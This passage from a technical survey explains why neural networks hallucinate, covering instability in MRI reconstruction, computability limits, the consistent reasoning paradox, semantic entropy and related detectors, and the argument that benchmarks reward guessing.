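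‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − Ψ(Ax)‖ + ‖Ψ(Ax) − Ψ(Ax′)‖ + ‖Ψ(Ax′) − x′‖.

The first and last terms on the right are at most η each. The two reconstructions must therefore be at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2η apart. Dividing by the distance between the measurements gives a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant:

L ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / ‖Ax − Ax′‖.

If the images are 1 apart, the error is 0.1, and the measurements are 0.01 apart, then L is at least (1 − 0.2) / 0.01 = 80. A change of 0.01 in the measurements can move the reconstruction by 0.8.

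Gottschling and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial tumour of size 0.4. It changed the measurements by only about 0.0056, because the scanner measured mainly low frequencies and the tumour consisted mostly of high ones. A network that perfectly recovered the images with and without the tumour would therefore have a Lipschitz constant of at least 72. They trained a network to recover both images well. A small change to the measurements then made it add a tumour to the healthy brain, and another made it remove the tumour from the other scan. Any network that recovers both images well has this problem, because adding Ax′ − Ax, the small difference between the two sets of measurements, to the healthy patient's measurements turns them into the other patient's.

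The classical method used for comparison was stable, but it did not show a tumour even when one was present. In the terms used for language models, it made a stable error. The trade-off between accuracy and stability is that a method can either leave out details that barely affect the measurements or recover them, in which case noise can create or erase them.

Training pushes a network towards the first option because it rewards small errors on the training images. If two of those images have nearly the same measurements and the network recovers both, it must be unstable, whatever its design. Requiring the output to agree with the measurements doesn't help, since a network that recovers both images perfectly already meets that requirement. Gottschling and colleagues found cases in which a network can have lower errors than classical methods only by being unstable, and its instability grows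 with its advantage. In some MRI-like problems, adding two training images is enough to make a stable network unstable, and the new images can be almost identical to existing ones.

These results concern the worst case, but random noise can also do damage. The harmful changes fill a region around the worst one, so random noise has some chance of landing there, though the theorem doesn't give the size of that chance. To illustrate the effect, the researchers added 100 random noise patterns to an image, one at a time, and picked the one that caused the largest artefact in Deep MRI's reconstruction. They repeated this with 20 new patterns and then with a single one. In each case, the network introduced a false dark area. The artefact from a single pattern suggests that such noise is not rare for Deep MRI, but the researchers tested only this network.

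The trade-off also appears in a medical systematic review, *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*. It warns that the risk of hallucination rises as scanners take fewer measurements, and that no method can achieve perfect accuracy, stability and freedom from hallucination at the same time. The review still treats hallucination and instability as separate risks. The mathematics supports this, because a program that always displayed the same healthy brain would be perfectly stable, with a Lipschitz constant of zero, but wrong about every patient with a tumour.

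### Networks that withstood attack

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, disputed the claim that networks are typically less stable than classical methods. They trained more than 25 networks and compared them with total-variation minimisation, a classical method that favours images made of uniform patches and has proven stability guarantees. Their tasks ranged from artificial signals to real knee scans, in which the methods reconstructed 102,400 pixels from 17,178 measurements.

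Genzel and colleagues searched for the worst noise of a given size against each network and against the classical method. Antun and colleagues had tested their classical methods on changes designed to fool the networks, so they had never looked for the classical methods' own weak points. In every task, Genzel and colleagues found networks that were at least as robust to the worst noise as the classical method. All the networks were robust to random noise, and the gap between the effects of worst-case and random noise was about as large for the classical method as for the networks.

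At the highest noise levels, some networks produced false ellipses. The classical method produced the same ellipses from the same altered measurements. The search had therefore added something to the measurements that looked like an ellipse, and the networks correctly reconstructed it.

One network trained on noise-free measurements broke down when the worst-case noise reached about 15% of the size of the measurements, but a version trained with added random noise did not. Genzel and colleagues suggest that the networks in the earlier tests may have been unstable because they were trained without noise. This can't be the whole explanation, because Antun and colleagues report that AUTOMAP's training data did include random noise. Perhaps there was too little of it.

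The theorem helps explain why training with noise works. Suppose again that the measurements of the healthy brain and of the brain with a tumour differ by 0.01, but each training measurement contains random noise of about 0.1. The noisy measurements of the two brains then overlap almost completely. A network that minimises its average squared error will output roughly the average of the two images, weighted by how common each is. If tumours are rare, the output will show almost no trace of one. Like the classical method, the network is stable because it does not recover both images, so the theorem's condition is not met.

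Genzel and colleagues' main measure, the average pixel-by-pixel difference, would hardly register such a loss. They acknowledge this and note that even the winning networks in fastMRI, a public scan-reconstruction competition, missed some tiny signs of disease. They also cannot prove that their search found the worst possible noise.

When they used the competition's original pattern of measurements, which left out whole lines of frequencies, both a network and the classical method produced false lines in the images. They attribute the false lines to this pattern, which puts some details of the image closer to the kernel. So the two groups largely agree that the kernel sets the limit, but they disagree about whether ordinary training produces networks that go beyond it.

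Later work is similarly divided. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) states that networks seem unable to reach high accuracy stably, but proves that they can be very robust when the noise is large. *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, a review, contrasts the results of Antun and colleagues with those of Darestani and colleagues, who found that classical methods were also sensitive and that networks were more robust. The title of Gottschling and colleagues' work still included the "accuracy-stability tradeoff" when SIAM Review published it in 2025.

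A robust reconstruction does not guarantee a robust diagnosis. Genzel and colleagues fed reconstructed images of digits to a classifier and searched for noise that would change its output. Small changes were enough, whether the images came from a network or from the classical method, even though people could still read the digits. A language model selects one token from a list, so it is more like this classifier than like a reconstruction network.

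### Networks that no algorithm can find

Better training cannot always find a network with the best possible balance of accuracy and stability. In *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021) proved that for some basic problems in scientific computing, stable and accurate networks exist but no algorithm can compute one, even if it uses random numbers.

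The limit depends on the accuracy required. In some of these problems, no algorithm can produce a network correct to K digits, but an algorithm with enough training data can produce one correct to K − 1 digits.

This can happen because a computer reads only finitely many digits of any number. If the correct output jumps when an input number changes by an arbitrarily small amount, a finite number of digits may not be enough to tell which side of the jump the input is on. A training algorithm has to work from those digits, so it may fail to find a good network even when one can be proved to exist.

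The barrier does not apply to every problem. According to *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), the same work shows that an algorithm can find an accurate and stable network under certain conditions, such as when a few numbers are enough to describe the image at each scale of detail. Colbrook and colleagues built such a network, called FIRENET.

Related results cover other tasks. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) reports that, for many simple classification problems, training a network of fixed design yields one that is either inaccurate or unstable, although accurate, stable networks exist. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can find the exact weights that minimise the error of a certain small network. It adds that the result concerns only the weights, and that a network with different weights might still compute nearly the same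 function.

### Two wordings of one question

*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024), which Hansen also co-authored, extended this argument to questions in words. In its main example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver a₁ and a₂ per second. The task is to find the treatment times x₁ and x₂ that make the total time as short as possible. This means minimising x₁ + x₂ subject to a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1, where neither time can be negative.

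The patient should receive only the faster treatment. If a₁ is 1/10 and a₂ is 1/2, that is the second treatment, for 2 seconds. If both rates are 1/2, any division of the 2 seconds between the treatments is correct. The right answer therefore jumps from one treatment to the other as a₁ passes a₂.

The difficulty arises because the question states each rate as a short computer program that approximates it to any requested precision. Many programs describe the same number, just as 1 and 0.999… do, so the same problem has many wordings. Bastounis and colleagues call reasoning "consistent" if answering one wording of a problem correctly means answering every wording correctly. They construct collections of such problems in which exactly one problem has more than one solution, and prove five statements about them.

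If each problem has only one permitted wording, there is an AI that answers all of them correctly. In the treatment example, the AI can compare the two rates to more and more digits until they differ, then choose the faster treatment. This fails only when the rates are equal, because the comparison never ends. But there is only one such problem, with only one wording, so the AI can store its answer.

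An AI that accepts every wording and always answers will answer infinitely many of them wrongly, however much time and memory it has. The proof builds questions from the AI's own code. In a simplified version, the program that supplies the rates runs a copy of the AI on the same question and reports both rates as 1/2 until the copy answers. It then adds a tiny amount to whichever rate makes that answer wrong. The earlier approximations remain valid because the added amount is smaller than their allowed error. More computing time doesn't help, because the rates stay equal until the AI answers.

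The first AI gets one wording of every problem right, so if it is made to answer every wording, it will be right under one wording and wrong under an equivalent one. This is prompt sensitivity, and the wrong answers are hallucinations in the broad sense, so the two faults occur together here.

The third statement is that no checking program can reliably detect these errors, even if it knows a correct solution. If the known solution uses only the first treatment and the AI chose the second, the AI is right only if the rates are equal, so the checker would have to know whether they are. Random guessing doesn't help either, since every randomised checker has some input on which it is right at most half the time. The fourth statement is that there is a wording for which an AI can give a correct answer that no AI can prove mathematically.

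The fifth is more hopeful. There is an AI that takes any wording of a problem and a time limit, and either gives a correct answer with a proof or outputs "I don't know". With a long enough limit, it answers every problem that has a single solution, but it always outputs "I don't know" for the one problem with several. No program can do all this without a time limit, because it cannot tell in advance whether more time would help. If two rates agree so far, its only safe response is to stop and output "I don't know".

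This result differs from the older argument that hallucination is inevitable because no general method can answer some questions, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. In the paradox, a program can solve every problem in the collection, and errors become unavoidable only when a program must handle every wording of those problems.

### How far the paradox applies to chatbots

Several of the theorem's assumptions fit language models poorly. One is that the system always answers, but a chatbot can decline, and developers can try to train it to do so.

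It also assumes that questions can be of any length. Bastounis and colleagues defend this by arguing that a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of 00…01 however long the string was, so a machine with human-level intelligence should manage too. But real models can read only so much at once. The theorem guarantees wrong answers on questions slightly longer than the AI's own program, at most 3,300 characters longer if the questions are written in the programming language MATLAB. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up about 16 billion bytes, and it can read about half a million characters at once, so such a question would not fit. Bastounis and colleagues reply that only the part of the code that handles arithmetic counts, and that this is usually tiny. In a language model, however, the same weights handle arithmetic and everything else.

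A third assumption is that the rates are given as programs whose outputs may agree to any number of digits. People rarely ask chatbots such questions, and errors like false dates and invented court cases don't depend on endless digits. The paradox also doesn't explain the measured sensitivity to prompts. The options in a four-option medical question can be ordered in only 24 ways, and the theorem doesn't prevent a model from answering correctly in every order.

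The standard of correctness is also strict. Under the theorem, an answer is wrong if it is more than 0.1 away from every exact solution. If a₁ is 0.5 and a₂ is 0.500001, choosing the first treatment is a hallucination under this definition, even though the patient would not notice that it takes 2 seconds instead of 1.999996.

Bastounis and colleagues tried the treatment problem on ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude. Each chatbot answered one version correctly and another incorrectly, and failed to judge whether a suggested answer was right, even when given a correct one. These errors don't test the theorem, which allows a program to be right about any finite list of questions. A better model could therefore answer every question they tried. Even if a program gives infinitely many wrong answers, they may be rare, so a detector such as semantic entropy can still work well on the questions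 people ask.

The inequality about scans is easier to apply to language models, because its derivation works for any function. If two prompts have nearly the same internal representation but need different answers, as with the questions about Marie Curie's second and third Nobel Prizes, a model that answers both correctly must change its output steeply between them. The steepness is harmless in this case because the prompt reaches the model exactly as the user typed it, whereas noise in a scan can be larger than the difference between a healthy patient's scan and a sick patient's. Typos could cause a similar problem if a misspelling moved a question's representation further than the distance to a different question's. Hansen and his co-authors have not measured whether this happens in language models.

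## The view that unstable answers are a sign of missing knowledge

In the instability view and the accuracy–stability trade-off, sensitivity is part of the problem, but Farquhar and colleagues treat it as a symptom of missing knowledge. If a model hasn't learned the answer to a question, its probability spreads over many plausible answers, and any irrelevant detail, such as the random seed, determines which one appears. Fixing the seed would make the model repeat one of these answers, whether or not it was true.

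In one example, the protein STARD10 transports lipids, but Meta's LLaMA 2 Chat 70B said at various times that it controls a growth pathway, the cell's internal skeleton, the exchange of DNA between chromosomes, and the making of lipids in the liver. When asked which country has fado as its national music, the same model named Portugal every time. Someone who saw only one answer to each question would find them equally fluent.

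### Ten answers to one question

Semantic entropy measures how unstable a model's answers are. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to a question at a temperature of 1, changing only the random seed. They also generate one answer at a temperature of 0.1, treat it as the model's best attempt, and grade it as right or wrong.

Software then groups the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" do. Another language model, GPT-3.5, checks for these implications. Its input includes the question, so the single word "Paris" can join the same group as a full sentence. An answer that matches no existing group starts a new one.

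If p_c is the total probability of the answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c.

Some companies hide their models' probabilities. In that case p_c is simply the share of the sampled answers that fall in the group, which works about as well. Suppose the ten answers split into groups of six, three and one. Then

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

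The score is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would score ln 10, or about 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. Ten answers with the same meaning would score −1 × ln 1 = 0.

The calculation does not use the correct answer. The 6–3–1 split scores 0.90 whether the right answer is in the group of six, the group of one or none of them. Ten identical answers score zero whether they are right or wrong. Semantic entropy can therefore help find errors only if a model's answers differ in meaning more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

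Grouping answers by meaning separates uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording. If a model gave the same correct answer in ten different wordings, the entropy over exact wordings would be 2.30, but the semantic entropy would be zero. The grouping can fail, however. When asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. Because a year does not imply a specific date, the software put these answers in two groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

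### The original tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They took 400 questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). The models answered in one sentence, and GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference answer.

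The measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the results were:

| Detector | How it works | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of ten answers over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model rates its own answer after seeing the alternatives it sampled | 0.698 |
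| Naive entropy | Spread over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A simple classifier learns from hidden states of right and wrong answers | 0.687 |

The advantage held across model families and sizes, with averages between 0.78 and 0.81. P(True) improved with model size, so the gap might close in more capable models.

For a test on longer texts, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Of the 150 factual claims in the biographies, 45 were false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Sampling answers to specific questions avoided the problem that one whole paragraph might discuss a person's family and the next their career. A claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its questions. This score identified false claims better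 than both a version of P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

Farquhar and colleagues count every wrong answer in these figures, including consistent errors such as learned misconceptions, which their definition of confabulation excludes. They therefore call the results a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. They also left out the unanswerable questions in a later version of SQuAD, because those questions are designed to induce mistakes.

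Farquhar and colleagues describe the errors they detect as "caused by a lack of LLM knowledge", but the AUROC shows only that wrong answers tend to be scattered, not why. A remark about their experimental design is better evidence. They withheld the passages that accompany some of the questions because the models made too few errors to study when the passages were in the prompt. Supplying the information removed most of the errors, as one would expect if the models lacked it. The passages would also have helped a model that had learned the information but could not reliably produce it.

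### Newer models and reasoning models

Results on newer models are weaker. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 sets of questions and tasks, including summarisation, coding and using software tools. It tested all 16 on four models with 3 to 14 billion weights, and a selection of them on Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers.

The table gives the AUROC, as a percentage, of three of the detectors on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. SelfCheckGPT also samples answers, but it measures how strongly they contradict the answer being checked. SAPLMA is a small network trained on labelled examples to recognise false answers from the model's hidden states.

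| Model | Semantic entropy: TriviaQA / TruthfulQA | SelfCheckGPT: TriviaQA / TruthfulQA | SAPLMA: TriviaQA / TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79 / 54 | 85 / 66 | 83 / 75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71 / 55 | 92 / 67 | 92 / 77 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 / 58 | 84 / 67 | 85 / 86 |
| Qwen3 14B | 71 / 60 | 83 / 67 | 87 / 75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 / 57 | 72 / 63 | 87 / 81 |

Semantic entropy scored between 58 and 62 on the four smaller models, averaged over all the tasks. On summaries it scored 52 to 56, barely better than guessing.

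Some of the shortfall comes from the implementation, because Li and colleagues used five samples per question instead of ten and a small entailment program instead of GPT-3.5. But SelfCheckGPT scored up to 21 points higher with the same samples and program, so the samples must contain information that semantic entropy does not use. In the 6–3–1 example, four of the ten samples disagree with an answer from the largest group, and nine disagree with the answer that stands alone. SelfCheckGPT would rate the lone answer as much riskier, whereas semantic entropy gives one score to the whole question.

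The missing-knowledge view predicts the drop on TruthfulQA. A model may have read the misconceptions behind those questions many times and may repeat them on every run, and a detector based on disagreement tracks consistency more closely than correctness. SAPLMA did much better on the same answers. Either the hidden states carry some trace of falsehood even when the samples agree, or SAPLMA, which was trained on other questions from the same set, learned which kinds of question the model gets wrong.

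The SAPLMA results also weaken an argument from the original study. Farquhar and colleagues reasoned that embedding regression can detect errors of any kind, including stable ones. Because semantic entropy outperformed it, they concluded that confabulations were a principal category of error. SAPLMA resembles embedding regression but uses a small network in place of the simple classifier, and it outperformed semantic entropy on every model and both question sets in the table. Which detector performs better therefore depends partly on how well each one is built, so the comparison gives little evidence about which errors are most common. Farquhar and colleagues' practical objection to trained detectors still holds, because embedding regression did worse on question sets it had not been trained on.

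Sampling takes more compute with reasoning models, because they write out a long chain of steps for every answer. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) tested seven of these models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS 120B, on three difficult multiple-choice tests. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.741. Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which takes a single run, scored 0.745.

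They also scored the text of the reasoning by dividing the number of hedges, such as "maybe" or "not sure", by one plus the number of checks, such as "let me verify". A chain with six hedges and two checks scores 6 / (2 + 1) = 2. Combined with the stated confidence, this score reached 0.790. A quarter of the answers had no hedges in their reasoning, and 96% of those were correct.

So in reasoning models, much of the uncertainty that sampling reveals is already visible in one answer. This fits the idea that the uncertainty exists before any random draw and that the draws only expose it. However, semantic entropy, which relies on sampling, did as well as the new score at choosing which questions a model should skip. The tests also made little use of semantic entropy's grouping of answers by meaning, because multiple-choice answers hardly need it.

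*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) argues that many studies overstate how well detectors work because they grade answers by how many words they share with a reference answer. When a language model graded the answers for factual accuracy instead, the scores of all the detectors tested in the paper fell steeply. Farquhar and colleagues' main results avoid this problem because GPT-4 graded the answers.

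Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, object that semantic entropy is based on probabilities, which discard some of the information in the logits. Two tokens with logits of 12 and 2 get the same probabilities as two with logits of 5 and −5, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. If the overall level of the logits reflects how familiar a question is, a detector that uses it could distinguish a well-learned answer from a guess that the model happens to repeat. Ma and colleagues report that their logit-based score detects hallucinations significantly better than semantic entropy does.

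### Changing the input instead of the seed

Semantic entropy computed from samples of a single prompt can miss an answer's dependence on the wording. Suppose a model gives one date in all five samples under one wording of a question and a different date in all five under another. Each set has a semantic entropy of zero, but the ten answers pooled together have an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69.

In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paraphrase the question, sample answers to each version, and group the answers with a method meant to be steadier than mutual implication. They report better detection than strong baselines on SQuAD and TriviaQA. Because they changed both the questions and the grouping, the overall gain doesn't show how much the paraphrases contributed. Farquhar and colleagues had earlier suggested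 rephrasing as an extension of their method, comparing it to cross-examination.

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, change the input without changing any words. They take a finished response, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the embeddings of all the prompt and response tokens at once, and compute the new probability of every response token. A token's probability depends only on the tokens before it, so one pass through the model gives the probabilities for the whole response. They repeat this 20 times and score each token by the variance of its log probability.

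For small noise, the tangent approximation used by Liu and Chu shows what this measures. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and g the gradient of the token's log probability with respect to the embeddings before it, then

variance ≈ σ² ‖g‖².

The score therefore measures how sensitive each token's probability is to small changes in the input. If the gradient has a length of 100 and σ is 0.001, the log probability typically moves by 0.1, enough to take a token from 77% to about 70% or 85%. A second version uses the gradient to choose an adversarial change instead of random noise.

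In one example, a puzzle in which football players swap positions, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly concluded that Claire was now "left" midfielder. It had given "left" a probability of 77%. Under noise this fell to 70%, and the correct word, "right", rose from 22% to 30%. A later sentence began with "At", which had a probability of only 25%, but the noise hardly changed it. The alternatives, "After" and "Now", led to the same conclusion. A low probability can thus come from a choice between harmless phrasings, whereas sensitivity to noise identified the word that determined the answer.

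Wen and colleagues collected 300 flawed responses to maths problems and 300 to logic puzzles from each of three small models, and used GPT-5.6 to mark the sentence where each response first went wrong. They checked whether that sentence was among the 10% that a detector rated most uncertain. The adversarial version caught it in 34% to 45% of responses, depending on the model and task, and the version using random noise caught it in 28% to 40%. A method that samples several responses and checks which sentences recur caught it in 15% to 31%. Sampling does badly here partly because it also flags the later sentences that follow from the first mistake.

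The ranking of the methods reversed when the same models wrote biographies of celebrities. The sampling method detected false claims with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.89, while the noise methods scored between 0.58 and 0.68. Wen and colleagues suggest that factual hallucinations arise differently from reasoning errors, because little in the preceding text supports the invented facts.

The result makes sense if the model lacks the fact. A wrong step in a puzzle depends on the sentences before it, so disturbing those sentences disturbs the step. An invented birth year depends on almost nothing in the prompt. If a model gives each of 40 years a probability of 2.5%, faint noise will leave them all near 2.5%, but ten samples will produce nearly ten different years. The samples vary widely even though the probabilities are not sensitive to the input, as with the model that gave two drugs an even chance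 under every order of the options. If high sensitivity to the input were the usual cause of invented facts, the noise methods should have detected them much better than they did. But the evidence comes from three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and one type of text, and adding faint noise to the embeddings is not the same as rewording the prompt.

### Knowing a fact and retrieving it

The main doubt about this view is that a model may have learned a fact and still fail to produce it reliably. Since nobody can simply look up a fact in a network's weights, the two cases have to be distinguished by the model's answers. One can call a fact missing if no fair prompt, meaning one that doesn't give the answer away, brings it out more often than guessing would. A fact is present but poorly retrieved if some fair prompts bring it out reliably and others don't, or if it appears repeatedly among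 sampled answers but not every time. Both cases make answers unstable.

In Farquhar and colleagues' own example of the cancer drug sotorasib, the answer alternated between KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D, which looks more like poor retrieval than missing knowledge. A model with no information about the drug would be unlikely to name the KRAS protein, let alone a mutation at position 12. The answers differed only in the last letter, and some of them were correct. The answers about STARD10 look more like missing knowledge, though even there one answer mentioned lipids.

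Several results from earlier sections also suggest that a model can give unstable answers even when it has learned the relevant facts. An irrelevant word such as "banana" made Gemini 2.5 Flash less accurate, but it cannot have deleted anything the model had learned. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, since those are the easiest to change. But the Llama model that attributed *Romeo and Juliet* to Charles Dickens, and then named Shakespeare in the same response, had clearly learned who wrote the play.

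Majority voting is a rough way to tell the two conditions apart. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of samples and six different wrong answers in 10% each. A single sample is more likely to be wrong than right, and the semantic entropy is about 1.75, nearly twice that of the 6–3–1 split. But the right answer is the most common, so a vote over many samples would almost always find it. If the model were guessing evenly among the seven answers, a vote would do no better than a single sample.

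Wen and colleagues report such a comparison for 100 precalculus problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 33% of them with a single response and 43% when it took the most common answer from several responses. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share rose from 63% to 69%. So the models made unstable errors on at least some problems they could solve. Wen and colleagues also took correct solutions, cut them off just before a sentence that the adversarial score had flagged, and had the model write that sentence again ten times. In the maths problems, the riskiest flagged sentence went wrong in an average of 31% of attempts by Llama and 22% by Qwen. These are reasoning errors, and errors in recalling facts may behave differently.

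The distinction affects how to respond to a high score. If the model lacks the fact, it should decline to answer or look the fact up, as Farquhar and colleagues recommend. If it has the fact, declining loses a correct answer that a vote or a different wording might have recovered.

A model can also give stable answers when it lacks the relevant knowledge. If it has no information about an obscure French painter, it might say every time that she was born in Paris, because more French painters were born there than anywhere else. The ten samples would agree, and semantic entropy would be zero. Guesses vary less when one stands out, so a model will usually give unstable answers about a birth year it doesn't know, but may not for a birthplace. Answers can also vary when the model knows the facts and can retrieve them. A request to name a city in France has many correct answers, and Farquhar and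 colleagues acknowledge that their score does not separate uncertainty in the question from uncertainty in the model.

Wen and colleagues note that a model may lack knowledge of something or recall it incorrectly. They concentrate on maths and logic partly because the two are hard to separate in questions that need a lot of knowledge. An experiment could separate them more cleanly by training a model on invented facts, so that researchers know which facts it has seen and how often. They could then ask about facts it had seen many times, once or never, and compare how much the answers vary. If missing knowledge is the main source of unstable answers, most of the instability should appear in answers about unseen facts.

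## The view that hallucination comes from statistics and rewarded guessing

Missing knowledge explains why a model's answers vary, but not why it answers instead of outputting "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training on text leaves a model unable to tell some facts from falsehoods, and that developers then judge the model by tests that reward guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, at Georgia Tech. *Nature* published a later version in April 2026.

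"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with an example in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### From judging statements to producing them

The first part of the account concerns pretraining, in which a network learns to predict a large body of text and becomes a base model. Kalai and colleagues compare producing statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

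They imagine a yes-or-no test. Half of its statements come from the same source as the training text, which they assume contains no errors. The other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Let V be the set of valid statements, E the set of plausible false ones, and |V| and |E| the number of statements in each. Any base model can take the test by a simple rule, which is to accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and reject it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

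err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the base model outputs a false statement, and err_iiv is its error rate on the yes-or-no test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total probability that the source of the training text gives to them.

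The proof covers the two ways the rule can fail the test. Whenever the rule accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability of more than 1/|E|, which adds directly to the model's error rate. If the rule rejects many valid statements, then much of the source's text lies below the cut-off. A well-calibrated model must put about as much probability there too, but each valid statement below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for only a little of it and the rest goes to false statements.

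Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, so the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. With 364 wrong dates, the cut-off is 1/364, so the rule rejects every date. This is correct for the wrong dates and incorrect for the right one, which makes err_iiv one half. Since the rule accepts nothing, δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, almost the same as the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

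The bound is only useful if there are many more plausible falsehoods than valid statements and if δ is small. The first condition holds for birthdays but fails for true-or-false questions, which need a separate theorem. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way base models are trained should keep δ small. If the probabilities of all accepted statements are multiplied by a common factor, and the rest are rescaled so that the total stays at one, the slope of the training error with respect to that factor has size δ. If δ were large, changing the factor would reduce the training error, so training should already have made that adjustment. They also cite OpenAI's finding that the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

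The assumption of error-free training text is unrealistic, but errors in the text would probably raise the model's error rate further.

A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. The bound allows this because such a model puts all its probability on a reply that is rare in ordinary text, which makes its δ large. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and decline the rest. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's web page about the research, likewise explains that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions cannot be answered, but that a model can avoid false answers by abstaining.

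### Facts that appear only once

err_iiv depends on the type of fact. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays are arbitrary and can't be inferred from other facts about a person. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays. Of these, 200 are about people whose birthdays appear only once, and the other 800 are about 100 famous people. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, although two thirds of the people appear only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text never gives that person's birthday. So if the next question comes from the same source, there is also about a 20% chance that the training text doesn't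 contain the answer. The method goes back to Alan Turing, who used it to estimate how much of a population is missing from a sample.

On those questions, a calibrated base model has no information about the birthday and will almost always name a wrong date. It should therefore be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions, if questions about each person are as frequent as in the training text. The errors concern the people whom the text leaves out. The model may have memorised every birthday that appeared once, since those birthdays only help to estimate how many are missing.

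The singleton rate is only an approximate lower bound on the error rate because the theorem subtracts δ and two further terms from it, one of which shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate would be at most about 20.1% with 100 million examples, so the lower bound cannot be much higher.

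### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers refine the base model in post-training, which could teach it to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, including GPQA and SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, nine score each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below an answer that is partly made up.

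Suppose a model has learned the answers to 60 of 100 questions. If it declines to answer the other 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, with a 10% chance of being right each time, it averages 64 correct answers and 36 false ones, and a leaderboard would rank it higher than if it had declined.

Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. For a confidence target t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is c, the expected score from answering is

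c − (1 − c) · t / (1 − t),

which is above zero only when c is greater than t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3.) The expected score is then 4c − 3, so a model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. In the example with 100 questions, the guesser would now score 64 − 3 × 36 = −44, and the model that declined would still score 60.

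Earlier versions of the SAT, an American university entrance test, penalized wrong answers, as do several Indian entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues differ from most earlier work on language models in stating the confidence target openly, because without it a model cannot determine how cautious to be. They also want to change the benchmarks that developers already compete on, arguing that a separate hallucination test would have little effect if most other tests still rewarded guessing.

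The calculation shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but it doesn't show that models keep guessing because developers pursue such scores. Kalai and colleagues report no experiment that changes the scoring during training. In a talk with the same title as the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical".

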